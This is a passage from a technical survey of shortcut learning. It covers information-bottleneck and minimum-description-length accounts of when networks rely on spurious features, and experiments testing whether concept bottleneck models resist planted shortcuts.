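They assume that the probability of each label given the full input is the same in both distributions, and that only the frequency of inputs differs. Under this assumption they prove that

$$H_{\text{train}}(T_{\text{train}}\mid T_{\text{ideal}})=0,$$

so within the training data the robust features fully determine the learned summary. If training covers every input that the ideal distribution contains, the two summaries are equivalent and compression is safe. This agrees with Ahuja and colleagues' result that a changed correlation does no harm when every combination occurred in training.

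If training covers only some of the inputs, the equation gives no such protection. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. The animal then determines the ground, so "grass or sand" satisfies the equation and is just as small and sufficient as "cow or camel". On the ideal distribution, the ground no longer determines the animal. The summary can also lose a stable feature. If two properties of an animal matter for its label but only one varies in training, the minimal summary omits the other. Better compression would solve neither problem, because the representation is already the smallest one that fits the training data perfectly.

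This analysis does not cover the original Colored MNIST, because reversing its colors at test time changes the probability of a label given the complete image.

### Later limits and extensions

Invariance can fix some failures of compression only if the training environments differ enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that IRMv1 can accept spurious features when the environments are very similar and those features give a low enough training error. In the XOR example, suppose a classifier copies the spurious bit with the confidence that fits the average of the two environments. If the bit is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, the IRMv1 penalty under the usual logistic loss is about 0.0075 per environment. With rates of 10% and 11%, the penalty is about 0.0001, or 65 times smaller, and a gain in training accuracy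 can easily outweigh it.

Invariance penalties can also suppress stable features. *DivIL* (2025) tested two such penalties, IRMv1 and VREx, on synthetic data with eight stable and eight spurious dimensions, and the learned representation captured some stable features more weakly than others. An entropy penalty would not restore the weaker ones, because it rewards dropping any feature that isn't needed for training accuracy.

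A more recent argument treats stable and spurious information as competitors for space. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) considers a representation $S$ with capacity $C$ and writes

$$I(S;X_{\text{stable}})+I(S;X_{\text{spurious}})\le C,$$

so capacity spent on the style of an image is no longer available for its content. This holds if style and content are independent. It can fail for a shortcut, which is by definition correlated with the stable feature. If the two always agree, a single bit carries one bit about each, and the sum is 2 with a capacity of 1. The argument therefore explains why irrelevant style can crowd out useful content, but not which of two correlated features a network will keep.

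*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) proposes a compression method that preserves the input's causal control over the label, meaning how the label would respond if someone changed the input, rather than information that predicts the label. This removes the reason to keep a feature that is only correlated with the label. However, the method requires the results of such interventions or enough causal knowledge to calculate them, and an ordinary labeled dataset provides neither.

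Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, apply similar ideas to language models that receive rewards for correct final answers. They assume that in training the shortcut $S$ makes the causal feature $C$ redundant for predicting the reward $R$, written $R\perp C\mid S$, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. This is the reverse of Ahuja and colleagues' fully informative case, in which the stable features make everything else redundant. Their bound on the shifted error is

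$$\mathcal R_{\text{OOD}}\ge(1-\eta)\,\delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works and $\delta$ is the minimum loss on the others. More training data of the same kind does not change $\eta$, so it does not lower the bound.

The proof, however, assumes a model that predicts from the shortcut alone. It follows almost immediately that the model fails wherever the shortcut does, but the bound does not show that compression produces such a model. The researchers describe the information bottleneck objective as a "conceptual surrogate" for training. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on final answers fell from 79.2% on ordinary mathematics problems to 43.6% when the prompt changed the rules, for instance by putting addition before multiplication. When trained with rewards for each step, the model fell only from 81.1% to 73.4%.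 Neither version had an added bottleneck, so these results are evidence about the two kinds of supervision.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, count features instead of bits. They prove that a hypothesis using few features generalizes if the training and test distributions overlap sufficiently on the features that determine the label and the features the hypothesis uses. All other features may change arbitrarily. A classifier that wrongly uses the background therefore has a guarantee only if the distributions also overlap sufficiently on the background.

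Ahuja and colleagues point out that when the input mixes stable and spurious features, a penalty on the number of input variables used cannot isolate the stable ones, but an entropy penalty on the output can. Aaronson and colleagues partly address the first penalty's limitation by extending their analysis to labels that depend on a few directions in the input space, which need not align with individual input variables. Their theorem also generalizes a classic bound on how many training examples a simple hypothesis needs, whereas the guarantees for IB-ERM and minimal sufficient statistics assume that the training distribution is known exactly.

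## Description length and the amount of training data

The feature that describes a finite dataset most compactly can depend on the number of examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses this idea to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut, when it will rely on the stable feature, and when more data will lead it away from the stable feature again.

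### The two-part code

Their account rests on the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender has $N$ labeled images and a receiver has the same images without the labels. The sender first transmits a predictor $p$ and then the labels, using the predictor's probabilities to shorten them. A label to which the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. The total length is

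$$J(p,\mathcal D_N)=L(p)+\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_N}-\log_2 p(y\mid x),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor.

On average, the second term grows in proportion to $N$. Part of it comes from randomness in the labels that no predictor can remove, and this part is the same for every predictor. Without it, the best predictor is

$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_p\Big[L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x\,\Vert\,p_x)\Big].$$

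Here $p^*_x$ is the true distribution of the label for input $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the number of excess bits per label that result from using $p$ instead. Each predictor's cost is therefore a straight line in $N$. If predictor 1 is shorter but has more excess bits per label, $d_1>d_2$, predictor 2 becomes cheaper at

$$N=\frac{L_2-L_1}{d_1-d_2}.$$

Treating the description length $L(p)$ as fixed is a simplification. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that for neural networks, the description length of a good enough predictor grows roughly as $\lambda\log N$, where $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the solution. It grows because more data justify specifying the weights more precisely. Since $\log N$ grows much more slowly than $N$, this should move the crossing points without removing them.

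### An invented example

Suppose a network classifies wildlife photographs and can learn one of three rules. All the numbers are invented. The shortcut uses the landscape and costs 200 bits plus 0.30 excess bits per example. The stable rule uses the animal's shape and costs 1,000 bits plus 0.10 per example. An environment-dependent rule recognizes which camera took the photograph and uses the patterns particular to that camera. It costs 5,000 bits plus 0.02 per example. The total costs in bits are:

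| Training examples | Shortcut | Stable rule | Environment-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,100 | 5,020 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,200 | 11,000 | 7,000 |

The stable rule gives a shorter total description than the shortcut above $800/0.20=4{,}000$ examples, and the environment-dependent rule gives a shorter one than the stable rule above $4{,}000/0.08=50{,}000$. The stable rule therefore gives the shortest total description only between these two sizes, which Marty and colleagues call $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$. This range would be empty if the environment-dependent rule took less than 1,320 bits to describe.

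If stronger pressure toward simplicity makes every bit of the predictor count twice, the crossing points double to 8,000 and 100,000. The preferred rule then changes from the stable rule to the shortcut with 6,000 examples, and from the environment-dependent rule to the stable rule with 60,000. The same pressure therefore hurts when the spurious feature is simple and protects when it is complex.

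The environment-dependent rule can stay accurate if only each camera's share of the photographs changes, because it treats each camera separately. It is likely to fail at a new camera, or if the patterns at a familiar one change.

### The test on digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the account on a version of Colored MNIST with a third feature. The network has to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or as 5 and higher. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colors are reversed. Each environment also has its own bank of $K$ watermarks, which are random patterns of 32 binary pixels. An image can have one of its environment's watermarks in its rightmost column of pixels. The watermark shows which color scheme applies, so it determines the label when combined with color, but not by itself.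 A network has to memorize $2K$ patterns to use this rule, so the researchers could make the rule more complex by increasing $K$.

Scenario A had no informative watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Color therefore predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always did. By the formula above, relying on color alone requires about 0.81 excess bits per label. In Scenario B, the two environments were equally common, which made color useless without the watermark. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before coloring the digits, so the digit predicted the final label only 85% of the time. Color and a watermark from banks of 50 patterns still determined the final label exactly, so using them required about 0.61 fewer bits per label than using the digit.

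Nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network directly. The researchers estimated it by prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, had applied to deep networks. The sender encodes the first labels with an untrained network. Sender and receiver then train identical copies on those labels and use the improved network to encode the next ones. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, the receiver ends up with the trained network although nobody has transmitted its weights. The estimated length of the final network $p_N$ is the number of bits spent beyond what $p_N$ itself would have needed:

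$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the network trained on the labels before $y_i$. This is the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

Marty and colleagues made a separate estimate for each feature by training networks on data in which they had shuffled the other features. To save computation, they retrained only at exponentially spaced dataset sizes. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, because a rough version of the digit rule has a shorter description than a complete one. The predicted transition is the dataset size at which the candidate with the shortest total description changes from one that uses one feature to one that uses another.

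They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes and measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it across the test images. In Scenario A, the networks shifted from relying on color to relying on the digit as the data increased. In Scenario B, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, then fell as the networks began to use the watermarks. Across many settings of label noise, color noise and bank size, the predicted and observed transitions had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. The networks needed less data to stop relying on color when it was noisier, and they relied on the digit up to larger dataset sizes when the watermark bank was larger.

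This agreement shows that how quickly and accurately a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it will use when several are present. It does not prove that networks minimize description length, because the estimate of description length itself comes from that learning speed.

The excess bits also measure length imperfectly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that training produces. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels well but doesn't memorize them so completely that the weights reveal them. The bound can fail for underfitted networks, and three such networks had a negative excess in their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Donoway and colleagues use a variant that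 subtracts the final network's loss on new data. This variant is near zero for random labels, so it measures structure that carries over to similar data and leaves out memorized examples.

### Gradual transitions and other networks

The theory predicts abrupt switches, but the networks changed gradually. Each of Marty and colleagues' candidates used a separate set of features, while a real network can combine partly learned digit features with the information that color still adds.

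A network may also keep the shortcut after it has become redundant. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of bits. A stable function of the bits determined the label, and a simpler, spurious function usually agreed with it. The simpler the spurious function, the longer the networks took to learn the stable one. With unlimited fresh data, they eventually learned the stable function perfectly, even when the two functions agreed 99% of the time. An ideal two-part code would then have dropped the spurious function, but it remained in the networks' representation, and the last layer's weights on it stayed fairly constant when the correlation was strong.

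The training-set sizes at which transitions occur may also depend on the architecture, and Marty and colleagues tested only a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared MLPs with Transformers on labels given by the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. MLPs kept improving on complex features as the data grew. Transformers coped better with noise but had difficulty with complex features even when data were plentiful. With a fixed number of training steps, adding distinct examples could even lower a Transformer's accuracy by slowing its training. This effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the data. It is therefore doubtful that a Transformer would switch to a complex environment-dependent rule at the same training-set size as an MLP. However, the comparison is loose because Paren's Transformers had about 35 times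 as many parameters and used different regularization.

Chest x-rays are a realistic case in which more data led networks to use the environment. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on x-rays from one hospital, then added x-rays from a second and tested on both. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses. The disease was more common at one hospital, so the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the pooled data. In 37 of those 47 cases, the networks improved on patients whose hospital suggested the right diagnosis and got worse on the others, as one would expect if they used the hospital.

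This differs from the watermark experiment in two ways. Adding data from the second hospital changed the correlations as well as the number of examples, and accuracy fell in 51% of combinations when the researchers kept the total number of x-rays fixed. Hospital identity was also easy to read from the images, so a preference for simple rules would have given little protection against relying on it.

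### Short representations and short predictors

An information penalty limits what a network passes on about each input, while a description-length penalty limits the complexity of the network itself. In Scenario B, a network could work out the label from the color and watermark and pass on only that prediction, much as a network could compute the XOR before the bottleneck in Ahuja and colleagues' counterexample. The prediction takes one bit, the same as the digit's class, and matches the training labels better. An information penalty therefore would not protect against the watermarks, however many there were, but a description-length penalty could, because each additional watermark makes the rule longer.

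Yang and colleagues relate the two quantities. For $m$ training inputs $X^m$, their representations $Z^m$, and an encoder $\phi$ with weights $\theta$, they show that

$$I(X^m;Z^m)\le I(X^m;Z^m\mid\phi)+I(X^m;\phi),\qquad I(X^m;\phi)\le\mathbb E[L(\theta)].$$

The first term on the right is the usual information bottleneck quantity, averaged over encoders. The second measures how much the encoder depends on the training inputs, and it stays small when the weights have a short description. Without the second term, an encoder that has memorized the training labels can still count as highly compressed.

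Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) proved in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that limiting information in the weights also limits information in the representation of future inputs, but not the reverse. They conclude that simpler networks learn to ignore nuisances, which they define as things that carry no information about the label. Shortcuts do carry such information, so the conclusion does not extend to them.

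Marty and colleagues tested none of the four constraints, so any prediction about them from this account is an inference. The IB penalty and discrete codes both, by definition, limit how much information the representation carries. *Codebook Features* (2023) calculates that eight codes from a codebook of 10,000 transmit 91 bits, compared with 16,384 for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers. But storing 10,000 such vectors would take about 164 million bits, so a predictor can have a long description even when its representation carries few bits. Codes should therefore offer no more protection against the watermarks than the IB penalty does.

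An ordinary concept bottleneck limits neither quantity directly, which allows leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds an information penalty to reduce this leakage. The penalty pulls each unit toward a fixed value for its concept. For concepts with several categories, these values act as prototypes.

Concept labels might still change which rule is shortest. A network that already computes "webbed feet" needs only a short additional rule to recognize a waterbird. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining similarly shortens the description of complex rules. If concept labels reduced the stable rule in the invented example from 1,000 to 400 bits, it would overtake the shortcut at 1,000 examples instead of 4,000. A label for "water" would shorten the shortcut rule instead.

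Prototypes come closest to limiting the predictor's length, but only in the final step, where a list of stored patches and a linear layer replace a more complicated function. The network that computes the patch features can be as complex as before. A short final step also doesn't favor stable features, because a patch of the lake in the background takes no more bits to store than a patch of the bird's beak.

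## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training data of concept bottleneck models

If concept labels shorten the rule for a stable feature, a concept bottleneck model should depend less on a planted shortcut than a standard network does. The best-known test uses TravelingBirds, a dataset that Koh and colleagues built for their 2020 paper.

### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In the training set, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place, so black-billed cuckoos always appeared on forest paths. In the test set, the researchers shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead. This broken correlation is harsher than the one in Waterbirds, where a few training birds appear on the wrong background.

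The table gives the share of birds that each model misclassified, in percent, with the results on ordinary bird photographs for comparison.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 13 to 14.5 points more accurate on TravelingBirds. They still got about half the TravelingBirds images wrong, at least twice their error rate on ordinary photographs. Part of that increase may come from the pasting itself. We can't rule this out because the published results don't include a test of birds pasted onto their training backgrounds.

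Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. Many species have brown wings, so brown wings appear on many backgrounds. If 40 of 200 equally common species have them, "forest path" has a correlation of 1 with "black-billed cuckoo" in training, but only 0.14 with "brown wings".

Sharing concepts across species does not make them independent of the background, however. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, so in training the kind of place determines both the species and every concept. A network could predict "brown wings" by memorizing 40 kinds of place. That rule is much longer than one based on the wing itself, whereas a shortcut for the species needs only one kind of place. In Marty and colleagues' account, sharing would therefore lengthen the shortcut without lengthening the stable rule. This is an inference, but it fits the concept errors. The bottleneck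 models got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per shifted bird, compared with about four on ordinary photographs, so the new backgrounds probably affected the concept predictions too, though much less than they affected the standard network's choice of species.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and limit their claim to cases where artifacts of the training data correlate more strongly with the label than with the concepts. This is why they warn about arbitrary concept sets.

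### The bottleneck or the labels

The standard network in this comparison also has a layer with one unit per concept, so the layer's width cannot explain the gain. The concept labels might, since training on them could make a network rely on wings and beaks even without a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues could have checked this by testing their network that learned the concepts as a side task on TravelingBirds, but they reported its error only on ordinary photographs. No later study seems to have tested such a network on TravelingBirds.

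Some indirect evidence suggests that the form of the bottleneck matters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reran TravelingBirds with several models trained on concept labels, including their own MixCEM, which represents each concept by a vector that can vary between images. Before any corrections to the concepts, plain CBMs were more accurate than MixCEM on the shifted birds, although MixCEM was among the best on birds with their training backgrounds. The researchers suggest that a fixed representation of each concept leaves less room for information about the background. But hybrid CBMs, which add unlabeled units to the bottleneck, also beat MixCEM, and it is unclear why those extra units would keep background information out. All these models lost their advantage when the researchers removed some of the concepts.

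*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% accuracy on TravelingBirds, compared with 51.8% for Koh and colleagues' best models. An energy-based CBM learns which concepts and labels tend to occur together, and can use this to correct an implausible concept prediction. The comparison reuses the 2020 results instead of retraining the older models, so differences in training may account for some of the 6.6-point gain.

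### Colored backgrounds

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, planted a simpler shortcut in the same bird photographs. They replaced the backgrounds with plain colors and gave each species its own random color, which appeared behind 80% of its training images. The rate was also 80% in one test set, but 30% in another. They also trained networks to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where blond hair was a sign of a woman. The shifted test set contained more blond men.

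Their own model, coop-CBM, has an additional output that predicts the label directly from the image features during training. The final prediction still uses only the concepts. A further loss, COL, pulls together the features of images that share a concept and separates the others. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Birds, usual colors | Birds, shifted | CelebA, usual | CelebA, shifted |
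|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9 | 27.7 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1 | 30.9 | 93.8 | 76.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2 | 30.8 | 93.8 | 76.1 |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6 | 32.9 | 94.7 | 80.1 |
| coop-CBM | 84.9 | 35.4 | 95.4 | 81.3 |
| coop-CBM with COL | 85.8 | 36.2 | 95.9 | 82.0 |

Every bottleneck model beat the standard network on the shifted birds, but a network that used only color would score about 80% on the first test set and 30% on the second. The standard network scored close to this, and the best bottleneck model was only six points above 30%. The spreads on the shifted birds are two to three points, so the differences between neighboring rows are not reliable. The results suggest that the bottlenecks reduced reliance on color by a small amount, less than in TravelingBirds.

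Joint training, which lets the label influence the concept scores, gave slightly higher accuracy under shift on both datasets than independent and sequential training, which do not. If the protection came from blocking everything except the concepts, the stricter independent and sequential models should have done better. This suggests that the concept labels provide much of the protection.

Coop-CBM contains the missing control, an additional output that predicts the species from features trained on the concept labels, without passing through the concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report only the final output's accuracy. Comparing it with the additional output's accuracy on the shifted birds would have shown how much the bottleneck contributes when the features are the same.

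The gain also depends on the kind of shift. When the researchers corrupted the bird photographs with noise, blur, snow and similar effects, without planting a shortcut, the ordinary bottlenecks brought no benefit. The standard network averaged 63.3%, the joint bottleneck 63.4%, the independent version 62.3% and the sequential version 61.8%. Coop-CBM was slightly ahead at 64.6%.

In another experiment, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou planted the shortcut in the concept labels. They added random noise to the labels, with the same noise level for all species in a group of 20, so that the amount of noise indicated the group. The joint model scored 71.0%, compared with 80.1% on the ordinary data, and coop-CBM scored 71.9%, compared with 83.6%. Coop-CBM's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 0.9. The experiment did not include a standard network, which has no concepts to contaminate, so it shows only that noisy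 concept labels lower these models' scores.

### A class number in the corner

In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023), Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues planted a shortcut by writing the number of the correct class in the upper left corner of every training image and leaving it out at test time. Their model, XCB, learns a set of yes-or-no concepts from images with written descriptions, without concept labels. Training encourages an image network and a text network to agree on which concepts are present. At test time, XCB uses only the image.

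The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of cases it finds. After the number disappeared, XCB scored higher than a standard network by 0.04 on drawings of colored shapes, 0.01 on birds and 0.02 on chest x-rays. On data that never had the number, XCB scored lower by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, respectively, so the constraint improved performance only when the training data contained a shortcut. For one example, a map of which pixels mattered showed the standard network focusing on the number and XCB focusing more on the shape.

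The researchers speculate that the text explains the difference, but XCB also changed the representation from continuous to discrete, and this comparison did not include an ordinary CBM. For the shapes and birds, they generated the descriptions from the images' attributes, so the text supplied much the same information as concept labels. An image network could also still use the shortcut to match the text network. Each class in the shapes dataset is a combination such as "red circle", so the number in the corner indicates both the color and the shape.

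### When the shortcut is one of the concepts

Shared concepts can weaken the link to a shortcut, but some concept sets include the shortcut itself. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) describes networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with the number and the color as concepts. All odd digits were green in training and all even digits were green at test time, so a network that relied only on the color concept would classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

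C²BM arranges the concepts in a causal graph and predicts each one from its direct causes. An algorithm first looks for links in the training data, and a language model then helps decide which are causal. The algorithm found the link between color and parity, and the language model removed it. In the other concept models, both concepts feed directly into the label.

C²BM nevertheless failed on the shifted digits, as did every other model. The graph controls how concepts affect the label, but a neural encoder still has to predict the concepts from the image, and all the encoders had learned to use the color. When the researchers replaced the predicted number with the true one, C²BM improved the most, reaching about 90% accuracy on parity, while correcting the color didn't help any model.

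This result is better evidence about the second half of the model than about its robustness. Parity depends only on the number, so reaching 90% with the number corrected shows that C²BM had mostly learned the right rule from number to parity. The improvement also implies that the encoder did not predict the number accurately in a new color, because correcting accurate predictions would have changed nothing.

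These tests support Koh and colleagues' condition. The bottleneck helps when the concepts are less closely tied to the shortcut than the label is, as in TravelingBirds. It does not help when a concept and the label carry the same shortcut, as with the colored digits. Even when the condition holds for each concept, the gain can be small, as with the colored backgrounds. The concept must also be easier for the encoder to learn from the stable feature than from the shortcut.

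### Deleting a concept

When a shortcut has a named concept, a person can delete it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed this kind of editing for models built on top of a trained network. For each concept, they find a direction $c_i$ in the network's representation $f(x)$, either by separating images with and without the concept or by encoding the concept's name with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The concept score is

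$$f_C^{(i)}(x)=\frac{\langle f(x),c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert_2^2},$$

and a sparse linear layer predicts the label from these scores. Deleting a concept means setting its weight in that layer to zero, which changes the model's behavior on every image. An ordinary intervention corrects one prediction at a time.

One set of experiments used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by which objects appear together. In one task, beds appear with one kind of animal in training and another at test time. Deleting the concept for the training animal and rescaling the remaining weights improved accuracy by almost half as much as fine-tuning on images from the test distribution. The edit helped less in a hybrid version that also feeds the full representation into the prediction, a path that the edit does not remove.

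In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) repeated the MetaShift test and got different results. They compared a linear CBM with their Hoeffding CBM, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to the concept scores and rewrites it as a sum of curves, one for each concept. Both models used about ten concepts per class. After training, they deleted the spurious concepts without refitting. Over six shifts, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear CBM and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the Hoeffding CBM.

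In the most extreme case, the training photographs showed beds with cats and the test photographs showed beds with dogs. Deleting the "cat" concept reduced the linear CBM's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, while the Hoeffding CBM's fell from 87% to 82%. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut.

The deletion exposes a dependence on the cat concept that the overall accuracy had hidden. But the linear model had recognized 78% of the beds when the animals were dogs, so it cannot have needed an actual cat. Its "cat" score may also have been fairly high for dogs. Or the score may add something to the "bed" total for nearly every image, so that deleting it lowers the total and another class can score higher, even if the remaining concepts still describe a bed. Bénard and colleagues explain their Waterbirds results similarly, saying that deletion without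 retraining leaves the classifiers badly calibrated.

The shape of the Hoeffding CBM's curves may also explain why it survived deletion. The curves tend to be flat at low and high scores and rise sharply in between, so a concept with a low score contributes almost nothing and deleting it changes little. In a linear model, even a modest score contributes in proportion to the concept's weight. Surviving a deletion therefore does not prove that a model has learned more faithful concepts. Deletion also did not make either model more robust in this test. It improved the linear CBM on none of the six shifts and the Hoeffding CBM on one, by 0.4 points.

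Removing spurious information from ordinary networks causes a similar problem. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports that three existing methods also removed features needed for the main task. The paper's own method, which estimates the spurious and useful directions together, did better on images but also lost accuracy as the spurious correlation in training became stronger.

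### Retraining after deletion

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found that ordinary retraining to rebalance a model after deleting concepts can restore the shortcut through other concepts. A post-hoc CBM trained on Waterbirds used concepts such as "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" to recognize waterbirds. After the researchers deleted the background concepts and retrained the model on the same images, it used "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

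Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first scores every training image on them, which gives an estimate $v_i$ of how much of the shortcut image $i$ contains. It then shuffles the labels to create a second dataset in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, and trains a classifier $\eta$ to estimate the probability that a pair of label and score came from the shuffled set. The weight of each image is

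$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of them have a matching background, waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data. An ideal classifier therefore gives them a weight of 10, and gives waterbirds on water a weight of about 0.53. CBDebug also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into images with low weights. For example, it may add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water.

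In one set of experiments, a language model decided which concepts were spurious. The worst-group accuracy of the post-hoc CBM, in percent, was as follows:

| Treatment | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 |
| Deletion only | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 |
| Reweighting without blended images | 61.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 |
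| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 |

The pattern on Waterbirds was the same when six people chose the concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 13.9% after deletion, 33.2% after ordinary retraining and 51.9% with CBDebug, though the CBDebug result had a standard deviation of 16 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Deletion was less damaging in PIP-Net, a prototype network, where it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that PIP-Net had more concepts left after deletion, because it learned 100 to 200 while the post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30.

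In the post-hoc CBM, CBDebug retrains only the last layer, so its gains resemble those that Kirichenko and colleagues got by refitting that layer on balanced data. The bottleneck helped by giving the shortcut a name that a person could recognize and a score that CBDebug could use to reweight the images. It did not keep the model from using the shortcut, since before debugging the model classified only about a quarter of the worst group correctly.

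### Concepts from language and vision-language models

Many newer CBMs replace human annotations with concepts from a language model, and use a vision-language model such as CLIP to score each image for those concepts. This saves the cost of annotation but removes a safeguard, because no human label determines what score a training image should get for a concept.

Bénard and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the background can affect even the scores for concepts that describe birds. The researchers kept only such concepts, including "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", and retrained the last layer. The linear CBM then recognized 77.3% of waterbirds on water but only 35.2% of those on land, and the Hoeffding CBM recognized 82.7% on water and 41.3% on land. The last layer receives only the concept scores, so accuracy should have been similar on both backgrounds if the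 scores depended on the bird alone. The scores for bird concepts apparently change with the background. CLIP computes them from a single representation of the whole image, including the background.

Bird concepts were still better than background concepts. The linear CBM recognized only 14.6% of waterbirds on land when retrained on background concepts alone. Choosing the right names therefore reduces the problem but does not solve it. Koh and colleagues' condition applies to the scores a model computes, and a concept's score can vary with the shortcut even when its name is unrelated to the shortcut.

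The scores can also include associations from the vision-language model's training. In Bénard and colleagues' linear CBM for satellite photographs, the concept "aquatic wildlife and marine habitats" made a forest prediction more likely. They suspect that the blue-green color of forests caused the vision-language model to score this concept incorrectly.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) concludes that learning concepts without any labels or names amplifies spurious correlations. In one example it describes, a model trained on dashboard-camera images learned concepts that mostly captured the background and missed red lights and stop lights. Weak supervision only partly fixed the problem.

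As of late 2026, no test like TravelingBirds appears to exist for concept bottleneck language models, which make predictions about text through named concepts. Comparable tests exist for ordinary text classifiers. *UNMASK* (2026) tests two, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In training, sentence pairs that share more than two words are more likely to be labeled "follows", and such overlap occurs in 88.5% of the examples. Removing the overlap lowered the classifiers' probability for "follows" by an average of 15 percentage points. Applying the same edit to a language model with a concept bottleneck, and to one trained on the same concept labels without a bottleneck, would test whether the bottleneck reduces reliance on shared words.

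## Experiments that correct concepts on shifted inputs

A shift can change a concept bottleneck model's prediction by making the concept scores wrong or by corrupting other information that reaches the label predictor along with them. Both effects can lower accuracy on shifted images, so experiments separate them by setting every concept to its true value by hand. If the model still does worse on shifted images than on normal ones after this correction, errors in the named concepts cannot explain the remaining gap.

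### How a concept score carries extra information

Suppose two equally common bird species both have striped wings, but one lives in marshes and the other in woods. If "striped wing" is the model's only concept, its true value is 1 for both species and cannot distinguish them. But the concept predictor could output 0.95 for a striped wing in a marsh and 0.75 for one in a wood. A person would read both as fairly high scores for stripes, while the label predictor can use the difference to infer the habitat, and from it the species.

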